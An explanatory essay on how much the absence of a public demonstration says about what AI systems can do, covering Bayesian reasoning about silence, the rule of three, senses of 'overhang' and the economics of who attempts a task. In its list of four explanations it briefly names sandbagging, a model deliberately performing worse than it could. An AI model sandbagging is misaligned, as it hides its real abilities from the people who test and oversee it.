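# What the absence of a demonstration shows about AI capabilities

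## What it means that no one has shown an ability

A capability is something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under stated conditions, which specify the model, its tools, its budget and how often it succeeds. The clearest evidence of a capability is a demonstration, a public instance of the system doing the task that other people can check. For many tasks, no such demonstration exists. People who regulate, invest in or study AI still have to decide what to believe about those tasks, and often they have little to go on except the absence of any known demonstration at a given date.

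People interpret the absence of a demonstration in two opposite ways. Some conclude that if AI could do the thing, somebody would have done it by now. The programmer Mike Judge made this argument about AI coding tools in September 2025. If developers were as productive with them as they claimed, he asked, "where is the flood of shovelware?" Shovelware is cheap software turned out in bulk, and Judge's figures showed no flood of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point with the image of an elephant leaving tracks as it walks through snow.

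Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that most of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools became good. Santo (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, had found Judge's question compelling at the time, but reported in February 2026 that monthly posts to Show HN, a forum section where programmers present things they have built, had more than doubled in a year. Tilley, in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, gave figures from the research firm Sensor Tower for Apple's App Store. New apps rose 30% in 2025 after years of decline, and the first quarter of 2026 brought 235,800, which was 84% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. Judge may still have been right about the spring of 2025. A rise in new apps also falls far short of showing the tenfold gain in productivity that Marcus was disputing, and Tilley calls AI tools only the likely cause. But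 the missing software began to appear in less than a year, and by 2026 its earlier absence was evidence only about older tools.

Another possible explanation for a missing demonstration is that nobody has really tried. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue this carefully in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that software can grade. Because testers run hundreds of these tasks, each one has to be short and cheap, and a system may fail one because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. Benchmarks mostly leave out long, expensive jobs. When a researcher had AI agents (models that act in steps, using software tools) write a compiler able to handle the Linux kernel, the experiment cost about $20,000.

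Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and 97.5% on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Many benchmarks had tested coding on its own, but finding out whether an agent could do the rest required someone willing to set up the job and pay for it.

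Both readings of a missing demonstration are too easy to use. "Somebody would have done it" assumes that somebody wanted to, tried properly and reported the result. "Nobody has really tried" can explain any failure, unless the person saying it also describes what a real try would look like.

### Four explanations

When nobody has shown an AI system doing something, at least one of these is true:

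1. The thing is infeasible: no laboratory could get an AI system to do it, even if it made the effort.
2. Nobody has attempted it.
3. Somebody attempted it badly, with a weak model, poor tools or too little money, or else the model held back and did worse than it could have (researchers call this sandbagging).
4. Somebody succeeded out of sight and did not publish.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A university team may fail with an old model in the same month that a company succeeds and doesn't announce it. Santo's guesses about the missing shovelware match three different explanations on the list: the tools still needed improvement, developers are bad at releasing what they make, and people had only just started.

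Only infeasibility supports the conclusion that AI can't do the thing. The absence of a demonstration is evidence of infeasibility only to the extent that the other three explanations are unlikely. That depends mostly on facts about people: who had a reason to try, how hard they tried, and whether they would have published. Someone who knows a lot about how language models work may still be badly placed to judge these facts.

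### What counts as being able

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities by which tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. This definition doesn't specify what "can" means for a system that has never performed the task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model can try. On this account, a model can have an ability it has never shown, much as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano.

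Under this account, anyone who tests a model also has to say what would count as success and where the model ends and its surroundings begin. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that takes in a string of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat everything around that function as a background condition of the test.

The most important part of the setup around a model is the scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) shows how much a scaffold can matter. In 72 runs, stronger models wrote scaffolds for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose average score without a scaffold was about 0.49. Every run improved on that score, by 0.275 on average, and the best scaffold raised it to 0.912 without any change to the model. Whether the small model "had" the ability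 all along depends partly on how we count the scaffold, because the stronger model had put some of its own competence into it. A claim that GPT-5.4-mini can or can't do these tasks therefore means little unless it specifies the scaffold.

Building a scaffold is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Other forms are writing better prompts, training the model further and allowing more computing time per answer. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and how it would have performed with better elicitation.

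### Feasible, whether or not anyone would bother

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers, among other things, when AI would make 32 milestones feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. According to *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), the survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, implement it in less than a year. It also told respondents to "[i]gnore the question of whether they would choose to."

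That instruction separates ability from will. One of the milestones was a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. A laboratory might be able to build such a robot for years and never do so, because the race would be expensive and the winner would gain little beyond publicity. A forecaster asked when the race will happen has to guess at laboratories' preferences and budgets as well as the state of robotics, but can ignore those preferences and budgets if asked only when it will be feasible. Someone reasoning from the absence of a demonstration has to consider them, because that person can observe only that the race has not taken place.

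"Feasible" is also a looser standard than "capable". It allows up to a year of building and training, so a task can be feasible even if no existing system can do it. The standard loosens further as laboratories grow richer, because a year of effort at a leading laboratory involves far more computing in 2026 than it did in 2016.

Grace's post is a worked example of judging feasibility without a full demonstration. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its system Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on 57 Atari games. The milestone was to outperform professional game testers on *all* of the hundreds of Atari games, which nobody had shown. Grace pointed out that other researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from a longer list, so success on them was probably not a fluke of selection. A rich laboratory could probably close any remaining gap within a year. Grace concluded that the task was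 more likely than not feasible. This is the right kind of reasoning, although the steps can be disputed. The random draw was from games that met several conditions, and developers had had about eight years to tune their methods to this particular set.

### Three things called an overhang

Writers on AI often call the gap between what is possible and what is happening an "overhang", but they use the word for three different things.

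The oldest use of "overhang" refers to spare computing power, or more broadly to any unused means of building stronger systems. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from 2020, describes a world that has been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but hasn't because nobody has realised it is possible. It raises the concern that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. In this kind of overhang, the chips and money needed to build the powerful system exist, but nobody has built it yet.

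"Capability overhang" can also refer to abilities that an existing model has but nobody has yet drawn out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term this way in March 2023, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Clark wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang because at its release neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what it could do.

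Since December 2025, OpenAI has been discussing a different issue, abilities that are well known but little used. Its executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the distance between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them. To measure it, the company compared how much reasoning its models did for subscribers to the same plan, and found that a user at the 95th percentile got seven times as much as the median user. This only compares customers with each other, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it does not measure the true ceiling of the tools. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), dismissed talk of a "capability gap" as a way to avoid admitting that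 OpenAI has no clear product-market fit.

The argument from silence concerns abilities that no one has yet drawn out. If an ability is underused, someone has already shown it, so the argument doesn't apply. Spare computing power also matters, but only as far as it could be used in the year of building that the definition of "feasible" allows.

In practice, writers mix these senses. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, defines the term much as OpenAI does, but one of his examples fits Clark's sense. Mollick asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for a book, and it built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he had not known it could operate.

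### Stating the claim so that silence can count

The claim "AI can't do X" is hard to test because it doesn't specify what would refute it, yet a great deal of research is summarised this way. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of testing. Of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclose whether the reasoning was switched on.

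Gringras and Salahshoor describe how a false impression could form without anyone behaving badly. In their example, a clinical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and ageing model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", and a doctor who reads it concludes that AI can't diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell how many of the failures a better model would have reversed, and they complain that readers can't tell either.

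The absence of a demonstration can be evidence about a claim only if the claim specifies a model or class of models, the help it gets, a budget, a success rate and a date, along with a test of success that a stranger could apply. The date matters more than it may seem to. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model a publication named was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. Such a study can still be good evidence about the model it tested, but wording its conclusion in the present tense can mislead readers about newer models.

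Repeated failures limit how high a model's success rate could plausibly be. If its chance of success on each independent try is *p*, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a rough upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the rule to 128 failed tries and gets about 2.3%. A 2.3% success rate is useless for surgery, but it may be plenty for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, because 200 tries would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. So two people who see the same 128 failures may disagree about whether the model "can" do the task only because they would allow different numbers of tries.

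Take the vague claim "AI can't release an app on its own". A testable version might be:

> As of 1 May 2026, no publicly available model can get a new iPhone app accepted into the App Store from a one-page brief in any of five attempts, for under $2,000 and with no human help after the start. This holds for any scaffold with a browser, coding tools and a developer account.

The experiment by Kapoor and colleagues comes very close to refuting the claim. Their agent stayed well within the budget but needed one piece of human help, a reminder about a mislaid credential. The claim therefore survives as worded, but it would be false if it allowed one such reminder. If the threshold were nine successes in ten attempts instead of one in five, a single success would not settle the question, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want testers to report success rates and costs alongside their best cases.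 The budget also affects how much the absence of a demonstration shows. At $1,000 an attempt, a very large number of people could have afforded to prove the claim wrong, so a long period without a demonstration would have been much stronger evidence than the same period for a task that costs $10 million.

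## Turning silence into a probability

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, gives a way to calculate how much a missing demonstration should count against the claim that AI can do something. The evidence here is silence, meaning that no demonstration is known as of a given date.

The calculation needs two probabilities. The first, F, is the probability that the capability is feasible, judged before taking the silence into account. The second, d, is the probability that somebody would have publicly demonstrated it by now if it were feasible.

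Suppose someone lists 1,000 tasks and gives each a 50% probability of being feasible. If that judgement is sound, about 500 are feasible and 500 aren't. Nobody will have demonstrated any of the infeasible ones. If d is 0.8, people will have demonstrated 400 of the feasible ones, which leaves 100. So 600 tasks have no demonstration, and 100 of those 600, or about 17%, are feasible. In general:

> P(feasible, given silence) = F(1 − d) / (F(1 − d) + 1 − F)

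Silence multiplies the odds that the thing is feasible by 1 − d, so the odds barely change when d is close to 0 and fall sharply when it is close to 1.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Two people who both set d at 0.77 can still disagree about whether AI can do the thing, because one who starts at 90% ends at about 67%, while one who starts at 10% ends at about 2.5%.

### What goes into the chance of being shown

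A demonstration becomes public only if someone tries, succeeds and publishes:

> d = (chance that someone tries) × (chance that a try succeeds) × (chance that a success becomes public)

All three factors assume that the thing is feasible, and the second and third also assume that the previous step happened. They correspond to the three reasons a demonstration might be missing even though the thing is feasible: nobody tried, the attempt was bad, or nobody announced the success.

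For a task that many people would profit from automating, the factors might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Then d is about 0.77, and silence lowers a prior of 50% to about 19%. If another task is just as likely to be feasible but almost nobody cares about it, the chance of a try might be only 0.05. With the other two factors still at 0.9, d is about 0.04 and the probability stays at about 49%, even though the technology may be identical. Raising those two factors to 1 would only bring d to 0.05, because d can never be larger than its smallest factor.

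The factors describe everyone who might try, taken together. If 100 groups each have an independent 2% chance of trying, succeeding and publishing, the chance that at least one does all three is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A task that needs few resources can therefore have a high chance of being demonstrated even when no particular person is likely to try it.

### How long the silence has lasted

The chance that a feasible capability has been demonstrated grows with time. Suppose that once a good enough model exists, publishable successes would arrive at random, at an average of two a year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−2*t*), which replaces 1 − d in the formula. The table starts from a prior of 50% and compares this rate with a much slower one.

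| Silence since the needed model appeared | If successes would arrive at two a year | If successes would arrive at one every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 42% | 49% |
| 6 months | 27% | 48% |
| 1 year | 12% | 45% |
| 2 years | 2% | 40% |

People also need time to write up their work. If that takes a month, a success could have become public in only one of the two months of silence, and at a rate of two a year the probability is still about 46%.

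Silence from before a model's release is evidence about older models, so the count of silent time restarts with each new model. Suppose two years of silence have lowered the probability that AI can do a task to 2%, and a laboratory then releases a model with a 30% chance of being able to do it if earlier models can't. The probability rises to about 31%, and further silence lowers it again. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and tried several times to settle, without success, before an AI system solved it. Their failures were a reason to think the problem was hard, but the system that solved it had not been tried on it in those years.

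In practice nobody knows how often successes would arrive. Tom Davidson faced a similar difficulty in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, about when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people in every area. The research group Epoch AI explains that Davidson's method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failed year lowers the estimate of that chance. If the estimate starts at 1%, weighted as if there had been one success in 100 years, then 50 real years of failure lower it to 1 in 150. The answer depends on the year the trials begin, which Davidson has to choose. Anyone who applies the time version to a narrower task has to make a similar choice about which AI model was the first that could have done it.

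### Runs of failures

Testers sometimes report failures along with the number of tries, which is more informative than silence. If all *n* tries fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 failures, for example, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

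Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Just as a surgeon can have no complications in a few dozen patients despite a serious complication rate, an AI system can fail several times in a row despite a useful success rate. According to the website Garry's List, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on a research problem by the mathematician Naskręcki; the first ten runs failed and the eleventh succeeded. After ten failures, the exact upper limit on its success rate is 26%, so a tester who stopped there would have had no grounds for concluding that the model couldn't solve the problem.

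Even a long run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. The same arithmetic applies to a different rare event, misbehaviour by models that developers have trained further. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically turn up no misbehaviour. That puts the upper limit on each model's misbehaviour rate at 0.15%, but it can't show whether the extra training made misbehaviour rarer. Comparisons of ability have the same problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. A system that solved none would have an upper limit of 4.4% on problems of this kind, so it could still be as good as Astra.

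The rule also ignores everything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three puts the limit at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead assume, with plenty of room for error, that the new dye is about as risky as the old one, and get a 95% limit of 0.11%. Supposedly neutral assumptions don't avoid the problem, because with zero events, different "neutral" assumptions give very different answers.

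They also show that an upper limit can look cautious but understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. In AI, assuming the highest success rate consistent with the observed failures is prudent for a regulator worried about misuse, but imprudent for a hospital that plans to rely on the model.

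All these limits assume independent tries. Suppose instead that 60 tries share one prompt, one scaffold and one strategy. If the model has the capability, there is a 40% chance that this method could never show it, even though another would. If the method can work, each try succeeds 5% of the time. Sixty failures then lower a 50% prior that the model has the capability to about 30%, whereas 60 failures in independent tries with a 5% chance each would have lowered it to about 4%. Another 600 failures with the same method would lower it only to about 29%, because repeating the method cannot rule out that it never works.

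Switching to another model gives only partly independent evidence, because models tend to make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around the same wrong value. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Neither study measured failures on long, open-ended tasks, but five leading models failing at something may count as far fewer than five independent failures.

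### Testing the slogan

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the usual reply to an argument from silence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, notes that the astronomer Carl Sagan applied the slogan to intelligent life on other planets, and that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, applied it to weapons that inspectors had not found in Iraq.

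By the formula, the slogan is strictly true only when d is 0. If a demonstration would raise the probability that AI can do something, then looking for one and not finding it must lower that probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in an essay on Read the Sequences that the present probability is a weighted average of what it would be after seeing the demonstration and after not seeing it, so if one is higher than the present probability, the other must be lower. How far the probability drops depends on how likely the demonstration was to turn up.

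Stephens reaches the same result when the hypothesis is uncertain, the evidence would be more likely if the hypothesis were true, and the reasoner uses everything known. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by. It stops being evidence if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, or if nobody went outside to look. Similarly, if a laboratory keeps its successes secret, the absence of a demonstration is not evidence that its AI lacks a capability.

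*Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (Sober, 2009) measures the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. If an AI capability is infeasible, silence is certain, so the ratio is 1 − d, where d is the probability of a demonstration if the capability is feasible. In one of Sober's examples, a net with wide holes can't catch small fish, so a catch without any is no evidence about whether the lake contains them.

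In medicine, the slogan is mainly a warning about weak tests. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But if the difference they were looking for existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding it statistically significant. At the usual threshold, a trial of two equally good treatments also gives a "significant" result about 5% of the time. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely whether or not the difference existed, so it was almost no evidence that the treatments were equally effective.

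Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors who counted the other 19 as evidence against the drugs would have been badly misled. A tally of studies in which AI "failed" can mislead in the same way if each study was too small to detect a modest success rate.

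*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) applies the slogan to AI, saying that "benchmark silence is not evidence of capability absence" because a model may work well without anyone publishing a score for it. This is nearly right where developers rarely publish scores. With d at 0.1, silence lowers a 50% probability only to 47%. But the claim is badly wrong where developers almost always publish good scores, since with d at 0.9 a missing score lowers the same probability to 9%.

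Philosophers of knowledge have studied the everyday form of the argument, "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out Sanford Goldberg's conditions for this argument. Some source must report reliably on such matters, enough time must have passed, and the person must have been in a position to hear any report but heard none. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the source and timing requirements into one condition, adequate coverage.

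Besides the three factors, d depends on whether a report would have reached the reader. If the reader had only an even chance of noticing a published demonstration, d is halved, and in the profitable case above, silence lowers the probability from 50% to 38% instead of 19%. Coverage can also be good on one subject and poor on another. Bayruns García imagines a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s who dismisses a report that police harass Black drivers, on the grounds that the newspaper would have covered it. The newspaper might cover sport reliably and still miss the harassment.

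In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to treating missing evidence purely as a question of probability. Scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any, and Brewer argues that this is justified because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. That is a good reason to ask why nobody has shown an AI system doing something, but it doesn't make the lack of a demonstration stronger evidence that AI can't do it. The formula is consistent with both points.

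### Where the formula misleads

The three factors are often linked. Suppose a success is certain once someone tries, and that the chances of a try and of publication both average 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a d of 0.25, and silence lowers the probability that the capability exists from 50% to 43%. But people may often try for a valuable secret and rarely publish it, while they rarely try for a curiosity but would gladly publish it. If the chances of a try and of publication are 90% and 10% in half of cases, and the reverse in the other half, d is only 0.09 and the probability falls only to 48%. If both chances are 90% in half of cases and 10% in the rest, d is 0.41 and the probability falls to 37%.

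Whether anyone attempts something may also depend on whether it is feasible. When specialists leave a problem alone because their private experience leads them to expect failure, their inaction is evidence that it isn't feasible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone would try if it were feasible and a 20% chance if it weren't. Learning that nobody tried then lowers a 50% estimate of feasibility to 33%.

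Invented inputs are a bigger danger, because the formula gives a precise answer whatever numbers are put in. Using a range is safer, but a range for the rate of successes needs care. Suppose it is equally likely that successes would arrive at two a year and that nobody will ever try. Someone who averages these into one a year will conclude that two years of silence lower a starting probability of 50% to 12%. Working through each possibility separately gives 34%, because a long silence is also evidence that nobody is trying. The starting probability can also be wrong. If a person chooses 50% partly because nobody has demonstrated the capability yet, putting that figure into the formula counts the silence twice.

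The first reported demonstration of a capability can be false, as several involving the Erdős problems were. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned, according to The Decoder, that AI systems have repeatedly "solved" problems listed as open whose solutions had already been published. By one count in Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 of the problems to "solved", mostly by finding old solutions in the literature. That is a real ability, but it differs from proving something new. The amount of human help can also be unclear. For First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI acknowledged that people sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and that for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

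How much a reported success shows also depends on d. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people will accept a false demonstration, whether or not the task is feasible. For the profitable task above, a reported success raises the probability that it is feasible from 50% to about 94%. For the task that almost nobody attempts, the probability rises only to about 64%, because even if the task is feasible, a true demonstration (about 4%) was slightly less likely than a false one (5%). Checking a reported success therefore matters most for tasks that few people attempt, where silence is also the weakest evidence. The 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* make it easier to check whether a model learned a solution from its training data. Epoch AI notes that no solution to any of them was known as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. For later models,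 testers can leave out any problem that someone solved before the training data ends.

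## Would anyone have paid to try?

A feasible capability stays undemonstrated if nobody tries, and people mostly try when they expect it to be worth their while. As a rule, someone makes an attempt when:

> (chance of success, as they see it) × (gain they can keep) > (cost of trying)

The gain can be money, reputation, knowledge or fun. The cost includes people's time as well as the bill for running the AI.

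Suppose an attempt costs $20,000, about as much as the compiler experiment that Kapoor and colleagues described, and success would be worth $10 million. Someone who would keep the whole gain should try if they think the chance of success is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $10 million is $20,000. Someone who would keep 1%, or $100,000, should make the same attempt only if they think the chance is above 20%, a hundred times as high.

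If nobody tries, an observer can conclude at most that everyone who could have tried put the chance of success below their own threshold for trying. When the trier would keep everything, this is strong evidence that success was unlikely, because people with $10 million to gain thought the odds were worse than 1 in 500. When the trier would keep 1%, even someone who saw a 15% chance of success would not have tried, so the lack of attempts is very weak evidence.

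The observer has learned what people believed, and those beliefs may have been wrong. People may have last tried the task with a model that is now two generations old. Twenty firms that stay away may all have read the same discouraging article, in which case their inaction is evidence of one opinion rather than twenty. Some of them may never have thought of the idea, so their inaction isn't evidence of any opinion.

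The rule also ignores risk. At a 0.3% chance of success, the $20,000 attempt has an expected gain of $30,000, but it loses money 997 times in 1,000. A company that can afford several hundred such bets may take it, but two founders with $50,000 in the bank would be foolish to try. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such risk was a general reason why too little research gets done. He argues in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that insurance can't solve the problem, because an inventor insured against failure would have little reason to succeed. Large corporations with many small projects partly solve it by acting as their own insurers.

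### Why the gains leak away

Inventors usually keep little of the value they create, so keeping 1% of a gain is less unrealistic than it may sound. Arrow treats an invention as a piece of information, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

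Patents help only a little. In one of Arrow's examples, elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests, and so does the next inventor, who now knows to examine chemically related metals. No workable patent law could collect payment from all of them. Arrow expects the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research.

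NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. In Nordhaus's model, they get about 7% in the first year, and competition then erodes their extra profits by 20% a year. The share varies widely. A drug company with a strong patent may keep a large fraction, while the benefits of better weather forecasts go almost entirely to people other than the forecaster. At 2.2%, the trier in the example would keep $220,000 and need a chance of success above 9% to expect a profit.

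A closer parallel to AI comes from poor countries. Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, study entrepreneurs who find out that a familiar product, such as cut flowers or footballs, can be made profitably in a country that has never made it. The product isn't new, so no patent protects the discovery. The first firm bears the whole loss if the venture fails, but other firms copy it if it succeeds.

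In Bangladesh, the company Desh sent 130 workers to the Korean firm Daewoo to learn to make clothes. Of these, 115 later left to set up their own garment exporters, many of which competed with Desh. Bangladesh had only a few garment factories in 1979, but by 1985 over 700 firms there were exporting clothes. In Colombia, Floramerica began exporting cut flowers in 1969 with an investment of $100,000, and by 1990 the country had about 250 flower exporters.

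Floramerica was selling $50 million of flowers a year by 1986, so a pioneer can lose most of the value of its discovery and still do very well. In these cases, somebody did try. Hausmann and Rodrik's argument implies that other industries would have been profitable but nobody started them, and they can't point to those.

Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job is often in the same position as the first flower exporter. The model already exists and anyone can rent it, but nobody knows whether it will work for this job. Finding out takes money, failed attempts and adjustments to prompts and tools. Once one firm shows that it works, its rivals can rent the same model and skip the failures. So when a demonstration would be easy to copy, its absence is weaker evidence that AI can't do the job.

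### Who might try

Companies looking for profit are only some of the people who might make an attempt.

| Who | What a success would bring them | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Sales of the model, investors' confidence, early warning of dangers | Their staff and chips have other profitable uses |
| Start-ups | Revenue from a product | Rivals can rent the same model |
| Academics | A publication and credit for being first | Small budgets |
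| Hobbyists | Enjoyment, attention, a tool for their own use | They pay with their own money and free time |
| Criminals | Money from theft, fraud or extortion | Risk of arrest, and older methods that still work |
| States | Military or intelligence advantage | Slow procurement and legal limits |

Laboratories lose less to copying than start-ups do. If a competitor copies a clever use of a model, the laboratory that sells the model gets another customer. The laboratory may still ignore the task, because working on it would take engineers away from other projects.

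Established firms have a weaker motive to invent than their size suggests. Arrow shows that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist earns $8 million a year and would earn $10 million with a much cheaper method. Inventing the method would add only $2 million a year to its profits. If the market were competitive and the saving large enough, an outside inventor could collect the full $10 million in royalties. So if the leading firm in a profession hasn't automated its own work, that is poor evidence that nobody could.

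Academics and hobbyists partly fill the gap. Arrow observes that most basic research has taken place outside industry, in universities, in government and among private individuals, who often care about things other than money. An amateur who enjoys the attempt may count the evening spent on it as a benefit. So people try many useless but amusing things within days of a model's release, while a dull task with a modest reward can go untried for years. A sponsor can make a dull task attractive by offering a prize.

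Most rows of the table are irrelevant to any particular task. For example, no laboratory or criminal wants the handwritten tax records of one small town transcribed, and a start-up couldn't earn enough from the job to survive. A local historian might pay $50 to try it, but might equally well never hear that it is possible.

### Coding agents and shopkeepers

Labs spread their effort unevenly across skills. They sell coding agents to programmers, who are expensive to employ and notice when a tool gets better, so every improvement to the model or its scaffold can earn money quickly. By contrast, few people would pay much for an agent that runs a snack shop.

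In September 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that hosts much of the world's software, described using AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its coding assistant, Copilot. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the job took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. GitHub kept releasing new versions of Copilot throughout.

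In the best-known attempt at shopkeeping, Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office in 2025. The shop lost money. Vending-Bench, a simulation from the same year by the testing company Andon Labs, had models order stock and set prices for a vending machine over a long period. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders.

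Anthropic blamed many of the shop's mistakes on the scaffold, which needed more careful prompts and easier business tools, and noted that better elicitation had brought rapid improvement in other fields. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, the company used newer models, added tools such as a customer database and made the agent follow set procedures. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. Because the models and the scaffold changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Even so, the first result was a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve with a year of work, which is the standard for "feasible".

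Unequal effort is only part of the explanation, because programming also suits language models unusually well. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that programs are text, so the internet contains millions of examples of the work itself, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and says that Claude writes compellingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Software can also check code automatically, whereas a shopkeeper may wait weeks to find out that a price was wrong. Computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, is harder still because working through an interface designed for human eyes and hands is slow and uses a lot of computing.

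These difficulties also affect what laboratories fund. A laboratory that expects slow progress on shopkeeping will spend its money on coding, so the gap between the two grows both because shopkeeping is harder to improve and because less is spent on it. A sceptic can reasonably say that laboratories neglect shopkeeping because they have made an informed judgement that it is hard. But that judgement is about the return on the next dollar, and a task can be a bad investment this year and still be feasible.

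AI models are also much worse at more general office work than at coding. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report by Kelly Hong, who tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall capabilities index. A failed attempt with current models is better evidence than no attempt at all. But this was one organisation's test of its own kind of work, so it doesn't settle what a laboratory could do if it trained a model for those tasks.

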